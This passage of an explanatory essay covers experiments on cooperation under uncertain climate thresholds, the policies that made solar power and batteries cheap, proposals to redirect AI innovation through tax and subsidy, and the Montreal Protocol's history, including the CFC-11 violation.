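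Cooperation broke down between a threshold range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as the arithmetic predicts. The 40% success rate for the range 145 to 155 understates how well those groups did, because the other six groups still had a 30 to 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With the range 140 to 160, even the best group bought only 139 chips, one fewer than the lowest possible threshold.

The prediction failed in one respect. Most players bought chips even beyond the dividing line, where a selfish player should buy none. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared these groups with others that faced no threshold. Groups without a threshold bought 49 chips on average, and groups with a threshold somewhere between 100 and 200 bought 77. Fear of an unknown threshold therefore raised effort, but almost never enough to reduce the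 chance of catastrophe, because even the lowest possible threshold was 100.

Uncertainty about the size of the damage harms cooperation much less than uncertainty about the threshold. Suppose the players know that the threshold is 150 but think the loss equally likely to be €5 or €25. Falling one chip short still costs €15 on average, so they still buy the 150th chip. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found that cooperation held up when the players were unsure of the damage and collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. For cooperation on climate change, scientists' uncertainty about where the threshold is therefore seems to matter more than uncertainty about how bad the damage will be, which economists have debated at length.

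Real uncertainty is probably worse for cooperation than the uncertainty in the game. A range with a sharp upper end gives the players a number to aim for, such as 155, beyond which they are certainly safe. Scientists rarely have such a number. In Barrett's model, coordination normally fails if the risk tapers off gradually instead, because the last cuts add too little safety to be worthwhile for any one country.

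### A warning halfway through

Scientists may be able to narrow the range in which a threshold could lie as it approaches. Some natural systems show early warning signals, statistical signs that the system is losing resilience and may be about to tip. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested whether such a warning would help a group avoid catastrophe if it had started without knowing where the threshold lay.

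In the experiment, 240 people recruited at the University of Western Australia played in groups of six. Each player had $40 and, in each of ten rounds, could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund. If the fund ended below the threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. In round 6, without notice, some of these groups learned that it was between $84 and $156 (a wide warning), and others that it was between $108 and $132 (a narrow one).

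Hurlstone and her or his colleagues' main comparison asks how many groups would have been safe had the threshold turned out to be $120.

Of the groups that knew the threshold, 90% would have been safe, compared with 70% of those with the narrow warning, 40% of those with the wide warning and 30% of those that stayed uncertain.

The gain from the narrow warning, from 30% to 70%, was not statistically significant. With only ten groups in each version, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 18% of the time. There is better evidence that the warning changed behaviour, because groups that got it paid significantly more in the last five rounds than groups that got no warning. But a group that paid exactly $120 after the narrow warning still had an even chance of disaster. Hurlstone and colleagues also calculated each group's actual odds of escape, which averaged 90% with a known threshold,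 42% with no warning, 38% with the wide warning and 61% with the narrow one. Only two of the ten groups with the narrow warning paid the $132 needed to be safe, although this would have cost each player only $2 more than a fair share of $120.

Groups that stayed uncertain about the threshold did far better in this game than in the chip game, where they had almost no chance of avoiding the catastrophe. This is probably partly because the range of possible thresholds started at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips did not. The players could also watch each other pay over ten rounds.

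We cannot use these experiments to put a figure on how precise a climate warning must be. The narrow warning left the threshold uncertain by 10% either way, but so did the range of 135 to 165 chips, with which every group failed. How much uncertainty a group can tolerate depends on how the loss compares with the cost of preventing it. If missing the threshold cost each player €150 instead of €15, the dividing line in the chip game would move from about 16 chips to about 158.

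Barrett cites an estimate that the threshold for the great polar ice sheets lies between 350 and 550 parts per million of atmospheric CO2. The concentration was already about 400 when he and Dannenberg ran their experiments. Warning signals can be false alarms or fail to appear, and the surest way to locate a threshold is to get close to it, by which point it may be too late to stop. Barrett told Climate Central that the uncertainty would have to fall almost to zero to transform the negotiations, and that it will never fall that far.

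### Promises, and who pays first

Knowing the threshold does not guarantee success either. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier game in which groups of six players had ten rounds to reach a known target of €120. Only half of the groups reached it, although missing it meant a 90% chance of losing everything. Barrett thinks the other groups failed mainly because the players could not communicate, let alone write a treaty.

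*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested this with a similar game, where missing the target meant a 50% chance of losing everything. In some groups, a computer made three players pay €12 in the opening rounds and let the other three pay nothing, much as rich countries used up more of the atmosphere's room for emissions before negotiations began. Players in some groups could also make non-binding pledges at two points in the game about how much they would pay.

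Without pledges, five of ten equal groups and two of ten unequal groups succeeded. With pledges, seven of ten equal groups and six of ten unequal groups did. The rise from two to six falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Early contributions by rich players separated successful groups from failed ones more clearly. In the first free round, rich players paid €3.17 on average in groups that succeeded and €2.06 in groups that failed. Poor players did not make up the difference when rich players contributed less. Rich and poor players also disagreed about fairness, as they do at climate summits, with 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreeing that the rich should pay more.

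Talking helps in other games too. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages about mood and expectations improved the results, but committed free riders ignored them. In *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* (Janssen, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2024), students ran an imaginary settlement on Mars without knowing what kinds of accident might strike it. The groups that survived had talked more, but all the groups were free to chat, so the talking may have been a sign of a cooperative group rather than the cause of its survival.

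Pledges mean much less when players have a reason to break them. In the chip game with a threshold between 100 and 200, players proposed an average of 166 chips for the group, then pledged about 158 between them and bought 77. Hurlstone and colleagues also found pledges below proposals and payments below pledges under wide uncertainty, and they compare this pattern to the Paris Agreement. The resemblance is real, but it is weak evidence that an unknown threshold causes the gap. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar gap with no threshold, where players proposed 116 chips, pledged about 110 and bought 49, so ordinary free riding is enough to produce it.

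### Students and states

Milinski accepts in the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* that a real conference is much more complicated than these games, but he is convinced that they capture the basic interaction. This is a reasonable defence of comparisons between versions of the game. Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to groups at random and changed little except the range of the threshold, and behaviour changed at about the calculated point. The small sums do not invalidate these comparisons, because the calculation depends on the loss relative to the cost, but a government facing ruin may still be more cautious than a student facing the loss of €15.

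The success rates in these experiments do not predict how a climate summit would turn out. In some ways, cooperation is harder in the laboratory than among states. The students were anonymous, could not punish anyone and, in the chip game, made only one decision that counted. States deal with each other for decades and can link climate to trade. A few states are also so large that they know their own choices could decide the outcome. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* points out that the world may be unable to avoid a threshold without emissions cuts by China and the United States.

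In other ways the experiments make cooperation easier than it is for governments. The students learned the result and collected their money at the end of the session, whereas losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by 2 to 7 metres over some 300 to more than 1,000 years, long after today's leaders have left office. The students also believed what the experimenter told them about the range, but no one can tell governments with the same authority where the climate's threshold lies, or AI's if it has one. Finally, every student lost money if the group failed, and none had the competing interests of an oil producer or a politician seeking votes in a coal district.

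Governments have more influence over the cost of prevention than over what scientists can learn about a threshold. In the chip game, if the price of a costly chip fell from €1.00 to below €0.20, a player would gain less than €0.15 by not buying one. Buying all 200 chips would then be stable even if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, as long as each player expected the others to buy theirs.

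## How policy made solar power and batteries cheap

Some real-world costs of cutting emissions have fallen by more than the 80% that would have rescued the chip game. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) reports that a solar module, the panel that turns sunlight into electricity, cost about $29 per watt of capacity in 1980 and $1.08 in 2012, after adjusting for inflation. The average price fell another 75% between 2017 and 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap*.

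*How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (Nemet, 2019), which draws on interviews with 75 people in 18 countries, credits the United States, Japan, Germany, Australia and China, roughly in that order. No treaty planned the result, their governments did not act together, and most of them had goals other than limiting climate change.

### Who paid for cheap panels

Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, built the first practical solar cell in 1954. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American space programme and the Defense Department made up more than half of the world market. They could pay more than $200 per kilowatt-hour because satellites have few other sources of power. After the 1973 oil embargo, the US government also funded research on solar power for use on the ground. Nemet (2012), in *Solar Photovoltaics*, puts the spending at over $1 billion in about a decade. He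 later gave a figure of $2 billion for 1975 to 1985 in a talk reported by the Wisconsin public broadcaster WPR. Nearly all of the 20 most important technical improvements date from those years. Universities and government laboratories made 10 of 16 later advances in cell efficiency.

American interest in solar power faded when oil became cheap again. For about a decade the industry survived by selling solar cells for calculators, watches, telephone relay stations and remote houses, because those customers would pay a high price without a subsidy.

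Japan created the first large market for solar panels on ordinary roofs. From 1994 the government paid half the cost of a household's system, then a third from 1997, then a shrinking fixed sum until the programme ended in 2006, according to the International Energy Agency's *Subsidy Programme for Residential PV systems*. About 200,000 households took part. Energy News Bulletin put the subsidies at over 130 billion yen, or roughly $1.2 billion at the time. The cost of installing a kilowatt fell from 2 million yen in 1994 to 665,000 in 2005, according to Japan for Sustainability. Nemet thinks the predictable schedule mattered a great deal, because manufacturers build bigger factories only if they expect to have customers for years. California's generous incentives of the early 1980s, by contrast, disappeared suddenly.

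Germany paid far more. A 2000 law set a feed-in tariff, which guaranteed owners of solar arrays a fixed price for their electricity for 20 years, and other customers covered the cost through their bills. The tariff quadrupled the world market and gave German engineering firms a reason to design machines for making solar panels. Estimates of the cost range from €130 billion over 20 years, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Sunspots*, to $200 billion, in WPR's account of Nemet's talk. Much of the cost came from the early arrays. Germany paid close to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for power from arrays built before 2009, while those built a few years later needed only 10 cents, according to Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016).

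Nemet calls the tariff Germany's gift to the world, but Germany could have subsidized its panels for less. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (2025) finds that homeowners and landlords put little value on income they will receive years later, which suggests that upfront grants, like Japan's, would have paid for more panels with the same money. The politicians behind the tariff expected German factories to make the panels. "We have to get the industry moving here," said Hermann Scheer, a member of parliament, in 2000. But the tariff paid the same for power from imported panels, and Chinese competitors drove most German cell makers out of business in the 2010s.

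Australia contributed a university laboratory in Sydney that trained many of the founders of China's solar industry. One of them, Zhengrong Shi, returned to China in 2001 with a plan for a small factory and spent months trying to raise $5 million. By 2008 his company, Suntech, was making 1,000 megawatts of modules a year, mostly for export. It went bankrupt in 2013. In her review of Nemet's book, republished by e-mc2.gr as *What Drove Solar PV Price Reductions?*, the economist Catherine Wolfram credits entrepreneurs more than officials with launching the industry. The dates partly support her, since slides by Nemet (2019) label 2000 to 2008 as the years of "scrappy startups" and place state support in 2009 and 2010.

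After that, Chinese provinces each wanted their own solar company and subsidised one. An industry that three or four conglomerates had once dominated now had many producers with thin profits. Nobody has published a reliable total for these subsidies. The International Energy Agency counted more than $50 billion of investment in Chinese solar factories between 2011 and 2022, but that figure includes both public and private money. Some of the silicon came from Xinjiang, and the United States has restricted imports from there because of forced labour.

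### Ten doublings

Economists summarise this kind of history with a learning curve, which relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made. Since the 1970s, the cost of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of that total.

Suppose a panel costs $100 when the industry has made its first million, and the cost falls by 20% each time total production doubles. At 2 million panels the cost is $80, and at 4 million it is $64. After ten doublings, at 1,024 million panels, it is $100 × 0.8¹⁰, or $10.74, a fall of about 89%. The first doubling takes $20 off the cost and needs only a million extra panels, while the tenth takes off $2.68 and needs 512 million. A fairly small number of early buyers can therefore bring the price down a long way. But each of them pays a lot, and most of the benefit goes to people who buy later, so a government had to persuade people to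 buy early.

The curve does not prove that buying panels makes them cheaper, because cheaper panels also sell better and laboratories may cut costs whether or not anyone is buying. Kavlak and colleagues tried to separate the causes with an equation that calculates the cost of a module from measurable quantities, such as the amount of silicon, the size of the factory and the share of sunlight that the module converts. Better conversion explains 23% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. Factory size was the largest cause between 2001 and 2012, at 36%, as a typical factory grew from about 13 to 1,000 megawatts a year. Practice on the production line, which gives the learning curve its name, contributed little.

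They then roughly estimated policy's share. If half the useful research was private, and companies did it because they hoped to sell panels, then policies that enlarged the market caused about 60% of the fall. If private research achieved nothing, which is unlikely, the share is still about a third. Both estimates attribute all market growth to policy, although some of it, such as demand for solar calculators, needed no subsidy. But they also leave out the contribution of government research. Market policies and government research together probably caused more than half of the fall, though no one can check the assumptions well enough to be sure.

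Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, modelled competition among 15 solar manufacturers and simulated 2010 to 2015 without subsidies for buyers. In his simulation, buyers installed 51% less solar capacity even if manufacturers innovated just as much, and 78% less once he allowed for the innovation that manufacturers would have skipped. He also found that German subsidies spurred innovation that led people to install more solar power, with 86% of that increase outside Germany.

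Wind turbines and batteries followed a similar course with different sponsors. From 1979, Denmark paid 30% of the price of a wind turbine if a national test station had approved the model. Lithium-ion batteries first improved without climate policy, because people wanted camcorders, phones and laptops. Electric cars came later and received much more government support. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that China spent about $231 billion supporting them between 2009 and 2023.

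The International Renewable Energy Agency found that electricity from new solar farms cost 4.3 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, down 90% since 2010, and that onshore wind power cost 3.4 cents, down 70%. Grid battery storage had become 93% cheaper. BloombergNEF, a research firm, put the average price of a lithium-ion battery pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $1,100 in 2010. The price of solar panels fell by over 90% between 2008 and the 2020s. Forecasters in 2008 had thought it might fall by 25 to 40%, according to Adair Turner, chair of Britain's Energy Transitions Commission, in a lecture quoted by The Irish Times in November 2026.

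### Why research follows the larger market

A subsidy for solar panels can change what inventors work on as well as what people buy. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the influence of prices and policy on which technologies get invented and improved. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous, 2012) sets out the best-known model of this for energy.

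In their model, scientists choose to improve either clean or dirty machines, depending on which inventions would earn more. Inventions tend to earn more in a larger market, where they have more customers, and in a more advanced technology, where scientists have more to build on. But the less advanced technology's output is scarcer and sells at a higher price, which gives scientists a reason to work on it instead. If customers can easily switch between clean and dirty energy, that price difference stays small and scientists choose whichever technology is already ahead. Coal and oil were ahead, so research kept improving them and the gap grew.

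One of the paper's simulations shows how strong this pull is. It assumes that a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty energy cuts its relative use by 3%. The reward for clean research relative to dirty research is then roughly the ratio of clean to dirty productivity, raised to the power 4/3. If clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, clean research earns about 0.4 times as much as dirty research, so a subsidy has to multiply its earnings by 2.5 before scientists will switch. If clean machines are 80% as productive, multiplying by 1.35 is enough. Once they have caught up, scientists stay in clean research without any subsidy.

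This is why a temporary subsidy can have a permanent effect. The model pairs the subsidy, which moves scientists to clean technology, with a carbon price, which cuts pollution now and shrinks the market for dirty inventions. A carbon price alone could also move the scientists, but it would have to be much higher and would reduce output more. Delay raises the cost too, because dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime and the eventual subsidy has to be larger.

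The result depends on clean and dirty energy being good substitutes. If they are poor substitutes, growth in clean energy also increases demand for dirty energy, and the policy can never end. Solar power was a poor substitute for gas after dark until batteries became cheap, and it still cannot power an airliner. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) found some evidence for the mechanism in car industry patents. Companies facing higher fuel prices invented more clean technology and less dirty technology. Companies with many dirty patents also tended to keep inventing dirty technology, as the model predicts.

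### Searching for the policies that cut emissions

Cheap equipment lowers emissions only if people use it in place of something dirtier. Most studies of how policy affects emissions start with a policy and estimate its effect. Stechemesser, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Climate policies that achieved major emission reductions*, started with emissions in 41 countries and looked for sudden drops, which they called emission breaks.

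Their method extends difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one country with the change in others over the same years. Normally the researcher specifies in advance where and when a policy began. Here, a machine-learning procedure searched many possible dates in each country and sector and kept only the drops in emissions too large to put down to chance. The team then checked a database of about 1,500 policies from 1998 to 2022 for any that the government had introduced or tightened around that time. They found 63 successes, which together cut emissions by between 0.6 and 1.8 billion tonnes of CO2, less than the world emits from fossil fuels in three weeks.

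Most of the successes combined several policies. Britain's power sector had a minimum carbon price, subsidies for renewable energy and a plan to close coal plants. American transport had tax incentives for cleaner vehicles and efficiency standards. Bans and subsidies tended to work better alongside a price or tax, much as the 2012 model would suggest. According to the OECD's *What works* (2025), which uses the same results, carbon pricing in developing countries did not reliably cut emissions from electricity, partly because governments set the price too low.

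The study found 63 successes among 1,500 climate policies, but its method can miss policies that work, so the other 96% did not necessarily fail. Michael Grubb, an energy researcher at University College London, called the study the most sophisticated to date, but objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of 1,500 climate policies* that searching for large breaks in emissions misses thousands of small measures that add up. The method can also barely detect the policies that made solar power cheap. When German subsidies lower the price of panels everywhere, emissions fall in the comparison countries too, so the method finds little difference between them and Germany.

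### Keeping a policy alive

Solar subsidies had to last for years to be worth much. *Institutions and Climate Change* (Campos, Ginefra and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on why some do. Germany and Britain had similar incomes, but Germany kept its renewable subsidies when they cost consumers about €7 billion a year, while Britain reversed its own at roughly £1 billion after hostile newspaper coverage and a rebellion by members of parliament. Germany's coalition governments shared the blame for higher bills, while a British government had to take it alone. German heavy industry also negotiated exemptions, and welfare payments softened the increase in bills.

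The German policy had also built political support for itself. Renewable energy employed about 338,500 people, more than coal, and when the government tried to cut the tariff in 2012, the states where they worked opposed the cut in the upper house. This preserved the old rates only briefly. Gerarden's data show that the tariff fell from the middle of that year, and panel sales fell with it.

The same kind of veto can protect coal, so it matters a lot which industry gets it first. German unions and companies used their access to government to get €40 billion for coal regions and a closing date as late as 2038. Britain closed its plants quickly, partly because its coal interests had no such access.

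Dedicated climate ministries also seem to help. A study of 169 countries in the same review found that creating one cut emissions by a cumulative 1.06 tonnes per person after five years, but only in countries with capable administrations. No arrangement binds a government that is willing to accept the political consequences of abandoning it. In 2025 the United States decided to end a solar tax credit of 25 to 30% within about 18 months, a much more abrupt change than Japan's schedule.

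### Rivalry, and more energy of every kind

This history suggests that governments can steer a technology without first agreeing on a treaty. The United States and Japan wanted protection from oil embargoes, Germany wanted a new industry and an alternative to nuclear power, and China wanted exports. These governments expected to get their money back at home, in jobs or security, unlike the countries in the ten-country example, which each spend 4 to get 1 back. The rest of the world got cheap panels as a by-product. The Irish Times column that quotes Turner also contrasts innovation, which it says responds to national incentives, with global cooperation, which it says fails.

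But rivalry was slow and wasteful. Solar power took six decades to become cheap, with long gaps when no government cared. Gerarden draws nearly the opposite lesson from his results. He argues that a country that keeps only a small part of the benefit will spend too little, and he calls for international coordination. Climate diplomacy probably helped too, since European governments that had accepted Kyoto targets had another reason to subsidise clean power. China now makes about 85% of the world's solar panels, a share that other governments may not tolerate indefinitely.

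A more serious reply is that clean energy has so far added to fossil energy more than it has replaced it. Solar power supplied 7 or 8% of the world's electricity in 2025, and renewables together were about to overtake coal as the largest source, according to Inside Climate News. But electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Fossil fuels still provide around four fifths of the total, close to their share at the start of the century, and the world burns roughly 50% more of them than it did then. Emissions from coal, oil and gas rose again in 2025, though a small fall is projected for 2026.

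Cheap solar power has still kept emissions lower than they would have been, because without it countries would have met more of their growing demand with coal and gas. But subsidies alone make energy cheaper without giving anybody a reason to close a working coal plant. Britain also used a carbon price and set a closing date for its coal plants, and coal's share of its electricity fell from about 40% in 2012 to zero by the end of 2024.

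### Doing the same with AI

Daron Acemoglu, who helped to write the 2012 model, wants governments to try something similar with AI. In *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gained from new technologies, he and Simon Johnson cite renewable energy as evidence that public pressure and policy can redirect innovation. They think companies put too much effort into AI that replaces or monitors workers and too little into AI that makes workers more capable. They propose subsidies for the second kind, a tax on digital advertising and more equal taxation of workers and machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that the United States taxes labour at more than 25% but software and equipment at about 5%, which in effect subsidises automation. Governments could even out these rates without having to judge particular AI products.

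A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a government can tax it without knowing anything about the factory that emitted it. AI has no such unit. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, lists this among the ways AI is harder, because instruments can measure warming but not AI's capabilities or, especially, its risks. The same AI program may also be good or bad depending on how an employer uses it. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-service agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least skilled. One company could use that gain to serve customers better, and another to dismiss an eighth of its staff.

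A government could score AI programs by the share of a company's income that goes to workers. But a clumsy program that needs many people to run it would score higher than one that discovers medicines with few staff, and the scores wouldn't show whether either program was safe. According to the essay, safe AI is also unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power became cheaper than coal.

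The lack of a measure comparable to carbon emissions may matter less for AI than it seems, because the solar subsidies were not based on measured carbon either. Germany chose to support solar power and paid for the electricity it produced. A government could likewise promise to buy tutoring software that improves test results in trials, or tools that find and repair security flaws. The harder problem is that many AI products run on the same general-purpose models, whereas solar research did nothing to improve coal plants. A subsidy for tutoring software also enlarges the market for the underlying model, which other companies can use to replace teachers.

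## The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer

Governments helped make solar power cheap by paying people to buy it. To protect the ozone layer, they used the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to set dates by which companies had to stop making certain chemicals, and most of the replacements came afterwards. The protocol is one of the few treaties that every country has ratified, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

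Ozone is a form of oxygen, and a thin layer of it high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more sunburn and skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers had used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays since the 1930s, because they do not burn and barely react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that this stability was dangerous. CFCs last long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

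Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

### From a prediction to a treaty

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, as the CFC industry often pointed out. Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays anyway, and by the early 1980s the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned CFCs in most sprays. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and data sharing but did not limit any chemical.

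Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) gives the figures in Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone. Before 1979 scientists had never seen a value below 220. The lowest reading fell from 194 in 1979 to 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994.

Molina and Rowland had not predicted this hole, and at first nobody could explain it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the negotiators left it out of their discussions for that reason, though it probably influenced the politicians at home. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the protocol on 16 September 1987. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown research aircraft into the hole announced strong evidence that chlorine had caused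 it.

The original terms were too weak to repair the ozone layer, because chlorine would have kept accumulating even if every country had complied. Governments then tightened the terms repeatedly. The dates in the table are for rich countries.

| Year and place | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1987, Montreal | Halve five CFCs by 1999 and freeze three halons, which are used to put out fires |
| 1990, London | End CFCs by 2000, add two solvents, create a fund for poorer countries |
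| 1992, Copenhagen | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, add methyl bromide (a pesticide) and HCFCs (milder substitutes for CFCs) |
| 1997, Montreal | Require licences for imports and exports |
| 2007, Montreal | End HCFCs ten years sooner |
| 2016, Kigali | Cut HFCs, which do not harm ozone but warm the climate |

### How the treaty works

Each member limits its production of the listed chemicals and its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A fairly small number of factories made the chemicals, so officials could count what left the factories and what crossed the border instead of measuring leaks from hundreds of millions of refrigerators. Within each group of chemicals, a tonne counts for more toward the limit if it destroys more ozone, which lets a country choose which chemicals to cut first.

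Developing countries got about ten extra years, until 2010, to phase out CFCs. A fund pays their additional costs of complying, and rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* describes a typical batch of projects, worth $14 million across 22 countries. Morocco is getting help to convert its fishing industry's freezers to ammonia, and Ecuador is converting a shrimp exporter's refrigeration plant as a model for about 75 others.

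Members can also apply for exemptions where no substitute works yet. Companies kept using CFCs in asthma inhalers for years after the general ban. Aircraft still carry one of the halons, and delegates discussed that problem again at talks in July 2026, according to *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) by the reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

Expert panels advise on such cases. One reviews the science of the ozone layer, another the effects of ultraviolet light, and a third the available technology and its cost. Many members of the third panel are engineers from companies that used the chemicals. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) credits this panel with much of the treaty's success, because engineers who met to judge whether a substitute was feasible also showed each other how to adopt it. Unlike the IPCC, the panel tells governments which uses of a chemical they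 can end and roughly when.

Governments could act on that advice quickly because of a voting rule that the climate convention lacks. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. But governments can bring forward the deadline for a chemical already on the list by "adjustment", which binds every member that has accepted controls on that chemical, without a new ratification. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The parties have so far always reached consensus, but the rule may still have mattered, because a government that knows it can be outvoted has less to gain by holding out.

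The treaty's members have mostly responded to violations with practical measures. In 1995 Russia announced that it would miss the deadline for ending CFCs. The other members accepted a later timetable and restricted Russian exports of the chemicals, while rich countries paid to close the factories, which stopped production in 2000. Smuggling was a bigger problem. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and smugglers brought so much of the gas into Miami in the mid-1990s that American officials compared its value with that of cocaine. The members adopted the 1997 licensing rule in response.

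### Why nearly every country joined

The protocol banned members from trading the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and later extended the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Barrett, the economist behind the chip game, argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that this ban turned protecting the ozone layer into a coordination game.

As with the trade penalty in the ten-country example, a country loses little by staying out while few others have joined, and it may even attract factories that want to escape the rules. Once enough countries have joined, even a government that doesn't care about the ozone layer is better off joining. To help reach that point, the treaty could enter into force only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first members knew they would not be alone.

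Barrett also explains why countries outside the treaty could believe the threat of trade sanctions. Sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, which tempts those countries to back down. But without the ban, CFC production might have moved outside the treaty, and members would have lost business while the ozone layer was still being damaged. Members therefore had a selfish reason to carry out the ban.

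South Korea fits this account. It first expanded its production of CFCs but joined in 1992, when it risked losing export markets for its refrigerators and cars. China and India fit it less well. Both refused to join until the London meeting created the fund, which was to have $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if both joined. They had less to gain from the treaty than the United States did, partly because ozone loss is small near the equator and darker skin gives some protection against skin cancer. They joined in 1991 and 1992, after the offer of money and with the trade ban about to take effect, so one cannot tell from their decisions whether the money or the ban mattered more.

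### Results, and the world without a treaty

Countries have eliminated 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026), while The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) puts the figure at nearly 99%. The atmosphere responds more slowly because CFCs last for decades. The amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared.

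The UN's 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to the WMO. American government researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by the 2070s, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page by NOAA, the American ocean and atmosphere agency.

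The size of the hole in any one year is poor evidence either way. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992. In 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of measurements, because unusually strong winds kept the air over Antarctica cold and isolated. The 2026 hole measured 10.5 million square miles, and Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

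Newman and colleagues (2009) also simulated a world in which nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3% a year. In their model, 17% of the world's ozone is gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, and the ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubles in the northern summer. Van Dijk and colleagues (2013) estimated that the treaty will prevent about 2 million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it will prevent 443 million cases and 2.3 million deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

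The climate benefit is large too, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's original measures will avert up to 1°C of warming by 2050, according to estimates relayed by IISD, a Canadian research institute. Young and colleagues (2021) calculated that without the treaty the world would be about 2.5°C warmer by 2100. About 1.7°C of that would come from the gases themselves, and the rest from carbon dioxide that plants damaged by ultraviolet light would not have absorbed. By either estimate, the Montreal Protocol did far more to limit warming than the Kyoto Protocol.

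These studies measure what the world avoided, which is more than the treaty alone achieved. If production had grown by 3% a year, it would have more than quadrupled in 50 years, and governments would surely have acted as skin cancer spread. Several had already banned CFCs in aerosols. Murdoch and Sandler (1997) examined the cuts that countries made in the late 1980s, before most of the limits applied, and found that these cuts matched what each country would have done out of self-interest. However, their evidence covers only those early cuts. The treaty probably contributed most later, when countries went from partial cuts to complete bans and developing countries joined.

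### The CFC-11 violation

Production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, should have ended everywhere by 2010, apart from exempted uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that someone was apparently still making it. Measurements at remote sites showed that the amount in the air was falling only about half as fast as before 2012, even though leaks from old foam and refrigerators should have been shrinking. The team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, and concluded that the new source was probably in eastern Asia.

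The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them in ten provinces admitted to using CFC-11, mostly because it was cheap. Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) studied measurements from the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where air from the mainland sometimes arrived with spikes of CFC-11. They ran weather models backwards to trace where that air had been. They found that emissions from eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, at least 40 to 60% of the global increase.

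China inspected foam companies, closed illegal production sites and promised better monitoring, although its inspectors found far less CFC-11 than the atmospheric data implied. The other members imposed no sanctions. Global CFC-11 emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes lower than the 2014–2018 average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level.

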